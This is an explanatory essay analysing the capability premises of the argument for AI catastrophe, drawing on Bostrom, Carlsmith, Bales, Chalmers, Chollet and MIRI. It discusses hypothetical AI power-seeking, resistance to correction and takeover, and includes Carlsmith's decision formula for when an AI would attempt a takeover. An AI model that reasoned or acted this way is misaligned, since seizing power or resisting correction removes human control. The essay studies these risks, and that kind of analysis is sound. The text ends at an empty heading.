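# Superintelligence and decisive advantage: the capability premises of the AI risk argument

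## The argument for AI catastrophe and what makes a premise part of its core

The argument for AI catastrophe holds that people may build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than themselves, that this AI may pursue goals at odds with human interests, and that humanity could then permanently lose control of its future. The best-known book-length version is *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), and much of the later debate uses his terms. Two of the argument's claims concern only capability: people can build AI that far surpasses them, and such AI could overpower them. The worry about the AI's goals depends on both claims, because a weak AI with bad goals does little damage and its owners can switch it off.

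People who accept the argument for AI catastrophe can still disagree about when superintelligent AI will arrive, how it will come about, and whether one system or many will matter. The conclusion depends on only some of the argument's claims. Identifying them requires a plain statement of the argument and an account of what makes a premise central to it. The most useful vocabulary for that account comes from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who studied how scientists hold on to theories that face contrary evidence.

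### The argument in five steps

1. People can build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Capability claim: the feasibility premise.)
2. People will build it.
3. Its goals may conflict with human interests.
4. Sufficiently capable AI, as one system or many, could take control from humanity against its resistance. (Capability claim: the overpowering premise.)
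5. So a catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future, is possible or even likely.

Steps 1 and 2 overlap, since people can build whatever they will build, but listing them separately helps because they attract different objections. Someone who thinks that intelligence cannot go much beyond the human level rejects step 1, while someone who expects governments to ban the work rejects step 2 but may accept step 1. Bostrom claims rather little about step 2. He thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive this century, and in his preface he excludes any claim of an imminent breakthrough from the argument.

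In Bostrom's book, step 3 rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. His example is an AI that cares only about calculating the digits of pi, which he thinks would be technically much easier to build than one that values human welfare. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals give an AI the same intermediate goals. The pi-calculating AI, for example, could calculate more digits with more hardware, and none if someone switched it off. It would therefore have reason, without any malice, to gather resources and remove threats, and people are both potential threats and made of usable matter.

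The premises that a superintelligence's goals "may conflict" with ours and that it "could take control" support only the conclusion that catastrophe is possible. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, a defender has to defend the claims that people will probably build superintelligence, that its goals will probably conflict with ours, and that it would probably take control.

Published versions divide the argument into different premises. Bostrom's summary claims that the first superintelligence might gain a commanding lead over everyone else, that its final goals could easily be alien to us, and that it would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit. The summary omits feasibility because earlier chapters cover it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a longer argument, which starts from the difficulty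 of specifying what we want an AI to do. In this version, the AI will probably adopt intermediate goals such as self-preservation, and it may improve itself repeatedly until it far surpasses us. When we notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it may resist, and by then its superiority in planning, persuasion and speed would make regaining control "virtually impossible".

Their third link is more specific than step 1 because it says that superintelligence would come from rapid self-improvement. Step 1 would still be true if human researchers got there slowly over decades. Their last link, that humans would almost certainly lose, is also stronger than step 4, which requires only that AI could win. Someone might refute the specific route or the near-certainty of defeat without refuting the five-step argument.

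Swoboda and colleagues also describe another path to disaster, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or cause an accident with it. This path may be the more urgent danger, but it requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with goals of its own, so it belongs to a different argument.

### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom first defines a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. The definition leaves open how the mind works, whether it is conscious, and whether it is a machine. Bostrom considers enhanced human brains and well-organised networks of people as other possible routes, but the argument for AI catastrophe concerns only machine superintelligence.

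Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a skilled person. Bostrom's closest term, "human-level machine intelligence", comes from surveys of experts and is less demanding. It means an AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Such a system could still be worse than skilled people in many fields. Human-level AI is not yet superintelligence on either definition, so its arrival would not by itself establish step 1.

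A project or AI has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The size of the lead required depends on the competition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, for example by wrecking civilisation and perishing in the process.

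A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival. Under Bostrom's definition, a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of global norms with real enforcement could all count, so a singleton is not bad by definition. A decisive strategic advantage does not automatically produce a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one, but it did not use the bomb to take over the world. He doubts that an AI would show the same restraint, because a unified agent need not fear betrayal by its own members and may not share the human aversion to large gambles.

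Neither term appears in the five steps. One way the overpowering premise could come true is for one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton against human wishes.

### Hard core and protective belt

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can specify observations that would refute it. Lakatos thought this too strict, because scientists often keep a theory for decades despite observations that contradict it, and he thought they were often right to. In a 1970 essay, reprinted in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978), he proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the claims its followers hold fixed. Its followers also make auxiliary assumptions, called the protective belt, which they revise when a prediction fails. In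 Newton's programme, the core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt includes assumptions about which bodies exist, how heavy they are, and how light travels through the atmosphere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a theory whose core *H* and auxiliary assumptions *A* together imply that astronomers will see *O*. If they do not see *O*, then *H* and *A* are not both true, but logic alone does not show where the error lies. Under Lakatos's negative heuristic, researchers always attribute the error to *A*, never to *H*. The accompanying positive heuristic is a partly worked-out set of hints about which assumptions to change next and how.

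Astronomers applied the rule to Uranus. By the 1840s they knew the planet was straying from the path calculated from Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that astronomers already knew every body large enough to disturb the orbit. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be and wrote to Johann Gottfried Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune on the night of 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted position.

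Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun was shifting in a way that the pull of the known planets did not account for, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or a group of asteroids, close to the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported a dark object crossing the Sun's face, and Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet, which he called Vulcan. Decades of searching failed to confirm it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, so this time the fault lay in the core of Newton's theory.

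The Neptune and Vulcan proposals followed the same reasoning. Each kept Newton's laws, changed the same assumption, and predicted something definite that observers could look for. They differed only in what the telescopes found, and Lakatos bases his standard of appraisal on this kind of difference. A revision is theoretically progressive if the new version of the theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation then confirms at least some of what it predicts. A programme is progressive if its revisions meet both conditions, and degenerating otherwise. The Neptune proposal met both. The Vulcan proposal predicted something new, but observers did not confirm it, so the proposal ended up as an ad hoc change, one that saves a theory from a failed prediction but adds no new testable content, or none that observers go on to confirm.

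The standard depends on a distinction between novel prediction and accommodation. A prediction is novel if nobody used the fact in building or adjusting the theory, whereas accommodation means fitting a theory to a fact already known. Lakatos at first set a stricter requirement for novelty, that the fact be surprising given rival theories and common knowledge. He required every revision to add new content but required confirmation only occasionally, so a programme can survive a long run of failures. He illustrated this with an invented story in which a Newtonian explains a planet's deviation from its predicted orbit by an unseen neighbour, the failure to find the neighbour by a cloud of cosmic dust, and the failure to find the cloud by a magnetic field that disturbed the instruments.

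### What "irrefutable" means

Lakatos calls the hard core "irrefutable" (the quotation marks are his) "by the methodological decision of its proponents", who have agreed to look for the fault elsewhere. Their decision is not evidence that the core is true. Astronomers protected Newton's laws in this way throughout the hunt for Vulcan, but the laws were wrong about Mercury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a core is often hard to refute because it predicts very little on its own. Newton's laws cannot be used to predict what will appear in the night sky until someone supplies the positions and masses of the planets. Similarly, the feasibility premise, "People can build superintelligence", does not specify a date or a design.

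Popper's followers dislike the idea of shielding a core. In *Popper's and Lakatos's philosophies of science*, Dmytro Sepetyi treats it as the central difference between the two philosophers and argues that Popper's critical rationalism cannot accept it, because it demotes critical discussion. Lakatos partly answers this objection by making the protection conditional. He writes that once a programme stops anticipating new facts, its followers may have to abandon the core. He is less clear about whether they should do so before a better theory exists. He insists that nothing falsifies a theory until a better one comes along, yet he treats Marxism as a failed programme without naming a successor.

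Bostrom makes a similar comparison in his preface. He expects his book to be "seriously wrong and misleading" but argues that the alternatives are substantially worse, including the default view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. A critic who accepts that standard has to offer a better account of where AI is heading, not just point out errors in the book.

All of this applies to AI only by analogy. The idea that the feasibility or overpowering premise belongs to a hard core is an analyst's reconstruction. Bostrom does not divide his claims into a protected core and a revisable remainder, and he says that many of them are probably wrong. Unlike Newtonian physics, the argument yields few dated predictions, so there have been fewer chances to see which claims its defenders choose to give up. Lakatos knew that reconstructions can make their subjects look better than they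 were. He wrote that the chemist William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, knew of contrary measurements and kept to his claim anyway. In a footnote, Lakatos admitted that the real Prout denied such measurements existed. He advised writing the reconstruction first and then checking it against what people actually did.

### Three tests for core status

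The check can start with whether the argument fails without the claim. The conclusion has to stay fixed, because a different argument may lead to a similar disaster, as the case of AI-designed weapons shows. If the conclusion is that AI itself takes control from humanity, step 4 passes easily. The claim that AI will reach superintelligence by rapidly improving itself does not pass, since step 1 doesn't depend on how AI gets there.

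Another test is whether defenders keep the claim fixed when evidence goes against them and change something else instead. Astronomers did this with the law of gravitation, first for Uranus and then for Mercury. The test works only where there has been contrary evidence, and it has to rest on what particular people wrote before and after that evidence appeared. It does not show whether they were right to keep the claim. To judge that, one has to check whether the changes they made instead led to confirmed predictions.

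The last test is whether the claim survives when defenders reformulate the argument. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed Sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them size, and finally let them pull on one another. The laws of motion and gravitation stayed the same in every version.

The tests can give different results, as they do for decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's three-move summary fails without this premise, so it looks like core in that version, but it is absent from the five-step version. A claim that is indispensable in one formulation and absent from another probably belongs to the belt, provided that defenders accept both as versions of the same argument. Early formulations call for some caution, however, because Lakatos remarks that a hard core develops slowly, through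 a long period of trial and error. A claim that defenders dropped early on may therefore never have been part of a settled core.

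## How strong the two capability claims need to be

The claims that people can build superintelligence and that AI could take control from humanity both come in weak and strong versions. Someone can accept that no law of nature rules out a mind far better than ours but doubt that anyone will work out how to build one. They can also expect AI to cause enormous damage but think people would defeat it. If the argument for catastrophe needs only the weak versions, objections to the strong ones don't refute it.

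### Two ladders

The feasibility premise has at least five versions, from weakest to strongest:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. People can build it.
3. People can build it with methods like today's, meaning large neural networks trained with a great deal of data and computing power.
4. It would arrive soon after human-level AI.
5. It would be orders of magnitude more capable than people, not just clearly better than the best of them.

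Anything people can build is physically possible, so the second claim implies the first. The stronger claims are less strictly ordered, because they concern different things: method, speed and extent. Researchers might need an entirely new method, take decades to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and still end up with AI vastly more capable than humans.

The five-step argument needs only the claim that people can build superintelligence. The stronger claims matter to it indirectly. If today's methods are enough to build superintelligence, the record of today's systems is evidence about it. If superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI, people have less time to notice a problem and respond. The further an AI's abilities exceed ours, the more plausible it is that it could overpower us.

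The overpowering premise has four main versions:

1. AI could do grave damage.
2. Many AIs together could displace people from control.
3. One AI system could defeat everyone else.
4. It could do so easily, by many different routes.

The argument requires more than grave damage, because people can suffer a terrible loss and still be in charge. The claim about many AIs is strong enough, since step 4 allows for one system or many.

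The two capability claims depend on each other. A mildly superhuman AI might overpower people if millions of copies of it were already running the power grids and the armies. An AI that started on a single server with no allies would have to be far more capable than we are. So the less capable a defender of the risk argument assumes the AI is, the more they must assume about its numbers, its position in the world, and the weakness of its opponents.

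### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

The AI Carlsmith has in mind has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out. And it understands the world well enough to see what it could do with power over people. He says explicitly that the first property does not require human-level AI or superintelligence. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and strategy but poor at most other work could have it.

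| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed AI does seek power in this way, and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
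| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 1 and 5 are the capability premises. Premise 1 requires a less capable AI than the feasibility premise does, but it adds that building the AI must be possible by a given date and financially feasible. Premise 5 matches the claim that many AIs together could displace us, because Carlsmith counts the power-seeking of all the systems combined. He compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have little control over their fate even though no single human rules the world.

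The 40% for premise 5 is the probability that AI *will* overpower humanity, not that it *could*. It assumes that AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and it also depends on how people react. Carlsmith thinks failures on that scale might lead to product recalls, new laws, treaties or outright bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. So people might stop an AI that could otherwise have overpowered them later. His probability that AI *could* overpower humanity in the same circumstances must therefore be at least 40%, because any AI that does so must be able to.

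Someone who was certain of both capability premises but kept Carlsmith's other numbers would arrive at a total of about 20% instead of 5%. More confidence in AI's power would probably change some of the other numbers too, so this is only a rough guide to how much the capability claims matter.

Carlsmith cautions against putting much weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warns that splitting an argument into many steps can make the overall probability artificially low, because people are reluctant to put any single step close to 100%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

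None of this assumes a fast takeoff. Carlsmith separates five ideas about takeoff that are easy to confuse: that it is fast, that it breaks with earlier trends, that it leaves one group far ahead, that AI-driven feedback makes progress explode, and that a single system repeatedly improves itself. For example, progress could be very fast and still leave several companies about equally advanced. He thinks serious risk can arise without any of the five.

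Assuming so little makes premise 5 harder to defend. As Carlsmith points out, an AI that outperforms the best individual workers does not necessarily outperform the best human organisations, which will have good tools and perhaps well-behaved AI of their own. An AI that could easily break into today's computer networks might do badly against the defences of its own time.

### Four ways to survive

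Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then turn the question around and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways, each with its own difficulty:

- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful. This has to hold against rapid recent progress and a great deal of money and talent.
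- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, although every country and company would gain by breaking it. The line between permitted and forbidden AI would also be fuzzy, and the clearer alternatives are drastic: banning all machine learning, or even programming languages.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us. Competition for scarce resources and our own efforts to control AI both give it reasons for conflict.
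- **Oversight.** We reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us. The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable the safeguards have to be, and there are limits to how reliable we can make them.

The four stories correspond closely to the first four steps of the five-step argument. Step 1 fails if there is a technical plateau, and step 2 fails if there is a ban. Good goals remove the conflict in step 3, and successful oversight would make step 4 false, because AI could not take control against our resistance.

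Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. Someone who gave each safeguard an even chance of working would get ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. A sceptic who relies on a technical plateau alone needs to be very confident in it to bring the risk close to zero.

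The weak point is the phrase "extremely powerful". Cappelen and colleagues define it as having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, which moves much of the overpowering premise into the first premise. A critic who believes that no AI could ever defeat humanity therefore has to say that AI will never become extremely powerful, however intelligent it gets. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) opens with a similar premise, that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Both formulations avoid a dispute about what intelligence is, but they merge the question of how capable AI will become with the question of how much capability is enough to overpower humanity, and these need different evidence.

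Cappelen and colleagues think human-level AI might be enough to threaten human existence. They imagine millions of human-level AIs controlling large parts of the economy and weapons systems, a route they call "supernumerosity". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that AI could threaten human existence even before it reaches human level.

If either argument is right, the feasibility premise in step 1 is stronger than necessary. The argument for catastrophe requires a combined claim that people can build AI capable enough to take control from humans, given how many AI systems there will be and what positions they will hold. Superintelligence is one way that claim could come true, and it is the way that requires the fewest assumptions about how much control people have already given to AI.

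The versions also differ in which outcomes they cover. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of any meaningful choice over our lives as failures to survive. They do not count a world in which AI holds political control but leaves people largely free in private life. The five-step argument counts that world as a catastrophe if the loss of control is permanent, so its overpowering premise can be weaker.

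### When takeover has to be easy

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith returns to what he calls the classic argument, which he finds in Bostrom and in much of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned of AI risk early on. He concludes that the argument relies heavily on the strongest claim about AIs' ability to overpower humanity, that some could take over the world very easily, with near-certain success, and by a wide variety of methods.

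It might seem odd that the classic argument needs so much, when a weaker claim is enough to show that AI *could* win. It needs the stronger claim to show that AI would *try*. In Carlsmith's framework, a rational AI compares its best plan for takeover with its best peaceful alternative. The comparison depends on how much it likes the peaceful option, how much it would value the world after a takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. A simple way to write this is that the AI attempts a takeover only if

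*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

where *p* is its probability of success, *S* the value it places on succeeding (less its dislike of the means), *F* the value of having tried and failed, and *B* the value of the peaceful alternative. If success is worth more to it than failure, the condition becomes *p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

In an example of Bostrom's, an AI is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists. A successful takeover would make it completely sure, and a failed one would get the paperclip destroyed. Then *S* is 1, *B* is 0.999 and *F* is 0, so the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. If takeover requires no resources and is certain to succeed, the AI should attempt it even for this modest goal, but with a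 1% risk of failure it does better not to try.

The number of ways an AI could win matters because developers may train it to avoid certain actions, such as lying or harming people. A strong aversion to lying might stop an AI whose only way to win involves lying, but an AI with thousands of ways to win can probably find one that its aversions do not cover.

Weakening the overpowering premise therefore makes the argument about the AI's goals harder to prove. If takeover is risky or there are few routes to it, it is no longer enough to show that a wide range of goals would give an AI *some* reason to want power. A defender has to say what the AI wants, how much it wants it, and what it stands to lose. An AI that needs allies can also expect to gain less, since it would have to share power with others whose values differ from its own. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments have neglected this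 case.

One could reply that AI will eventually be powerful enough to take over easily, so cases where takeover is hard only delay the problem. Carlsmith is unsure of this, and he thinks the delay matters anyway, because people could use weaker AIs to improve their defences before stronger ones arrive. A reader who commented on the framework doubted that even an easy takeover would be worthwhile, since an AI might achieve most of its goals by working and trading within the law. Another reader answered that "very easily" already rules out large sacrifices and risks. That answer is incomplete, because even a takeover without large sacrifices can bring too little extra benefit to be worthwhile.

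Some people who expect humans to stay in charge also claim that takeover would be easy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds superintelligence could neutralise every rival easily and at little risk. Its supporters accept the strongest capability claims but reject step 3 of the argument for catastrophe, because they expect the builders to keep control of their AI. Supporters of another view, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much human work but not to let any one actor prevail over all others, so their disagreement is about capability.

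### Why power for AI need not mean less for people

Suppose AI does gain a great deal of power. It may seem to follow that people lose theirs, but Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a *Philosophical Quarterly* article, shows that this needs a further argument. The simple version runs as follows:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI will gain power.
3. So others, probably including people, will lose power.

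"Power" is ambiguous between power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, and power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through the money she earns, and her patients gain it through better health, so nobody has to lose power. Power-over requires someone to be subject to it, but it need not disempower anyone. A good basketball coach, for example, has power over the players with their consent and for their benefit.

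The first premise is true of illegitimate power-over. The second rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what an AI can achieve, and so about power-to. "Power" means different things in the two premises, so the conclusion does not follow.

Bales also separates three losses that people might suffer. *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* means that they can no longer build flourishing lives, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. These losses can occur separately. If AI took the rest of the galaxy and left us Earth, people could live well and still have no say in most of how civilisation developed. The conclusion of the five-step argument is closest to disenfranchisement, so it could come true without daily life getting worse.

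One way to repair the simple argument is to show that AI would seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that this works only in a "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to control us but weak enough to need our work or fear our resistance. Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade. Even the winner of a war loses resources, and people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled.

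Another way to repair the argument is to show that AI would gain power-to at our expense, by taking the land, energy and materials we live on. This does not depend on a Goldilocks zone, because an AI that neither needs us nor is threatened by us could still use up what we need. But the AI would need very broad goals. An AI that advises on one share purchase in the next minute has no use for the world's resources, whereas one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might always have a use for more.

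Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the existing case for that speculative. Defenders of the argument who, like Carlsmith, don't rely on superintelligence have to explain how AI would become that powerful without it. Two of the claims Bales lists suggest how this might happen: AI systems could outnumber people, and people could voluntarily give them a great deal of power.

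## Is there a limit to intelligence near the human level?

One reason to expect the technical plateau that Cappelen and colleagues describe is that human minds may already be close to the upper limit of intelligence. Researchers could then build human-level AI but be unable to make it much more intelligent.

### Evolution, hardware and Go

Evolution shaped the human brain under constraints that machines do not share. The brain has to run on the energy an animal can get from food, its signals travel along slow nerve fibres, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI risk for two decades, points out in *The Problem* (2025) that a much wider birth canal would make it harder to walk upright, and that this limited how large human brains could become. Engineers can sometimes get ten times as much computing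 power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution also never selected our ancestors for science, and people are poor at some of its basic skills, such as mental arithmetic.

Bostrom thinks we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we were the first to start one. Culture changes much faster than genes, so a species would start building a civilisation about as soon as it was clever enough, before evolution had time to make it much cleverer.

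*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists his comparisons between brains and computers. Digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. A computer can have far more components than would fit in a skull. Its owners can copy its software as often as they like and edit it without damaging the original.

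These ratios show that neurons are far from the fastest components that physics allows, but they don't measure how much faster a machine would think. A brain makes up for slow neurons by using tens of billions of them at once, and MIRI concedes that computer hardware is still far less energy efficient.

The board game Go is a good test of whether the best human performance marks a limit, because people have studied it for more than two thousand years. According to MIRI, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. AlphaGo Zero then learned the game by playing against itself, without any records of human play, and after three days it was far better than any person.

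It is less clear how typical this is of AI. *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outperforms people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. One commenter thought this false of chess, mathematics and essay writing, and true of Go only if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals. A defender of the essay agreed that the claim was exaggerated and offered a milder one, that people usually fall behind within a handful of years once AI can compete with professionals at a task. The milder claim still counts against a limit near the human level, because AI would pass that level, only more slowly.

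Go is unusually easy to practise. It has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no machine can go far beyond what human civilisation has achieved. It is weaker evidence about what machines could achieve in medicine or politics, where practice is slow and mistakes can do serious harm.

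### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

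Each form of superintelligence suits different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually develop the others. If he is right, a ceiling on the quality of thought would not rule out superintelligence, because machines could still be faster and more numerous than people.

Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, doubts that speed has much to do with intelligence. He says that a program might owe its superiority to a very large memory with a good index, and that engineers can always get more raw speed by running more processors in parallel. This is partly a dispute about words, since a mind that thinks a million times faster than its opponents has an enormous advantage in any contest with a deadline, whether or not we call it more intelligent. However, speed does not help with a problem that a human-quality mind could not solve in any amount of time.

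### Chalmers's argument from extendible methods

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues for superintelligence in numbered steps so that critics can say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

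One of Chalmers's arguments that people can build human-level intelligence is that evolution has already produced it. People have foresight, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers admits that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck. We can't infer how much from our own existence, since only a species that had been lucky could ask the question. But the amount of luck needed affects how hard human-level intelligence is to produce, not whether it is possible.

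The step beyond the human level goes as follows:

1. If people create AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something such as a war or a ban intervenes.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on step 1. Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, copying a brain into a computer more accurately only gives a better copy. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. A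 method like brain copying might still help researchers find an extendible one.

Someone who believes in a ceiling at the human level will deny that any method is extendible there, so the argument does not refute that belief. But it shows that, for the belief to be true, several quite different methods would all have to keep improving up to the human level and then stop. Chalmers finds this implausible. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. He also considers the possibility that we are at a local peak, where every small change makes a mind worse. He answers that minds can vary in a huge number of ways, which leaves many routes upward, and that designers can jump to a distant design without passing through the ones between.

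Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only AI somewhat better than the best human. To reach superintelligence, Chalmers adds the premise that more intelligent systems can design still more intelligent ones.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Some critics deny that machines can surpass human intelligence at all. Others think that machines could surpass it but would gain little practical advantage. A third group denies only that the gains are unlimited, but the argument for catastrophe does not depend on unlimited gains.

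A common objection is that the discussion treats intelligence as a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this linear view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to combine brilliant insights with errors that few people would make. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether even humans are truly general, and argue that AI should specialise.

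Neither position rules out superintelligence. One system can exceed another at nearly all cognitive tasks without a common scale, as long as we can compare them task by task. Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires one ability that helps a system build others with more of that ability, such as skill at writing programs that write programs, and a second ability that we care about and that increases with the first. He calls it an open question how closely such abilities increase together in machines.

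The objection is that progress in one area does not automatically bring progress in the rest. If that is correct, even very capable AI might never count as superintelligence, but Carlsmith's version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gives the complaint a mathematical form in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that general intelligence does not exist, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when we average over all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers with an example about coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for one particular biased coin. A more general rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and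 *N* tails as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next throw is heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 2/3. The rule can learn any bias, but it misses patterns in the order of the throws. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, the rule ends up giving heads a one-in-three chance each time, while a person soon predicts every throw.

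In a world where every sequence of throws was equally likely, the person would do no better than either rule. But our world has patterns, and some minds find more of them than others. The theorem therefore rules out a mind that is best at every conceivable problem, but it allows one that is much better than ours at the problems we actually face.

### Environment and culture

Chollet argues mainly that a brain is only one part of a larger system. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve every major problem. In his view, human ability comes mostly from civilisation's books, tools and institutions, which also limit what a better brain could do. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up the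 conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole production line to go faster.

Chollet argues against large practical gains. He accepts that civilisation may eventually create AI more intelligent than a single human, but he expects it to become another contributor to slow, collective progress.

MIRI replies that we can learn little about differences between possible minds from differences between people. The most gifted human's brain is about the same size and design as everyone else's. Sexual reproduction also keeps any individual from having complex mental machinery that others lack. If a new ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to refine it. Chimpanzees, like humans, depend on their environment, and even the cleverest cannot build rockets, but it doesn't follow that no human can.

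Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but denies that it must need much. Human Go players learn from a culture of teachers and recorded games, while AlphaGo Zero instead learned from three days of practice. An AI that has read much of what people have written also starts with more knowledge than a child alone in the jungle.

Chollet's objection is strongest where the necessary knowledge is not yet written down and self-play cannot supply it. For example, nobody can learn how a new drug affects people over ten years just by thinking harder. Better judgement about which drugs to test would prevent many failed trials, but each remaining trial would take as long as before.

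### Hard problems and chaos

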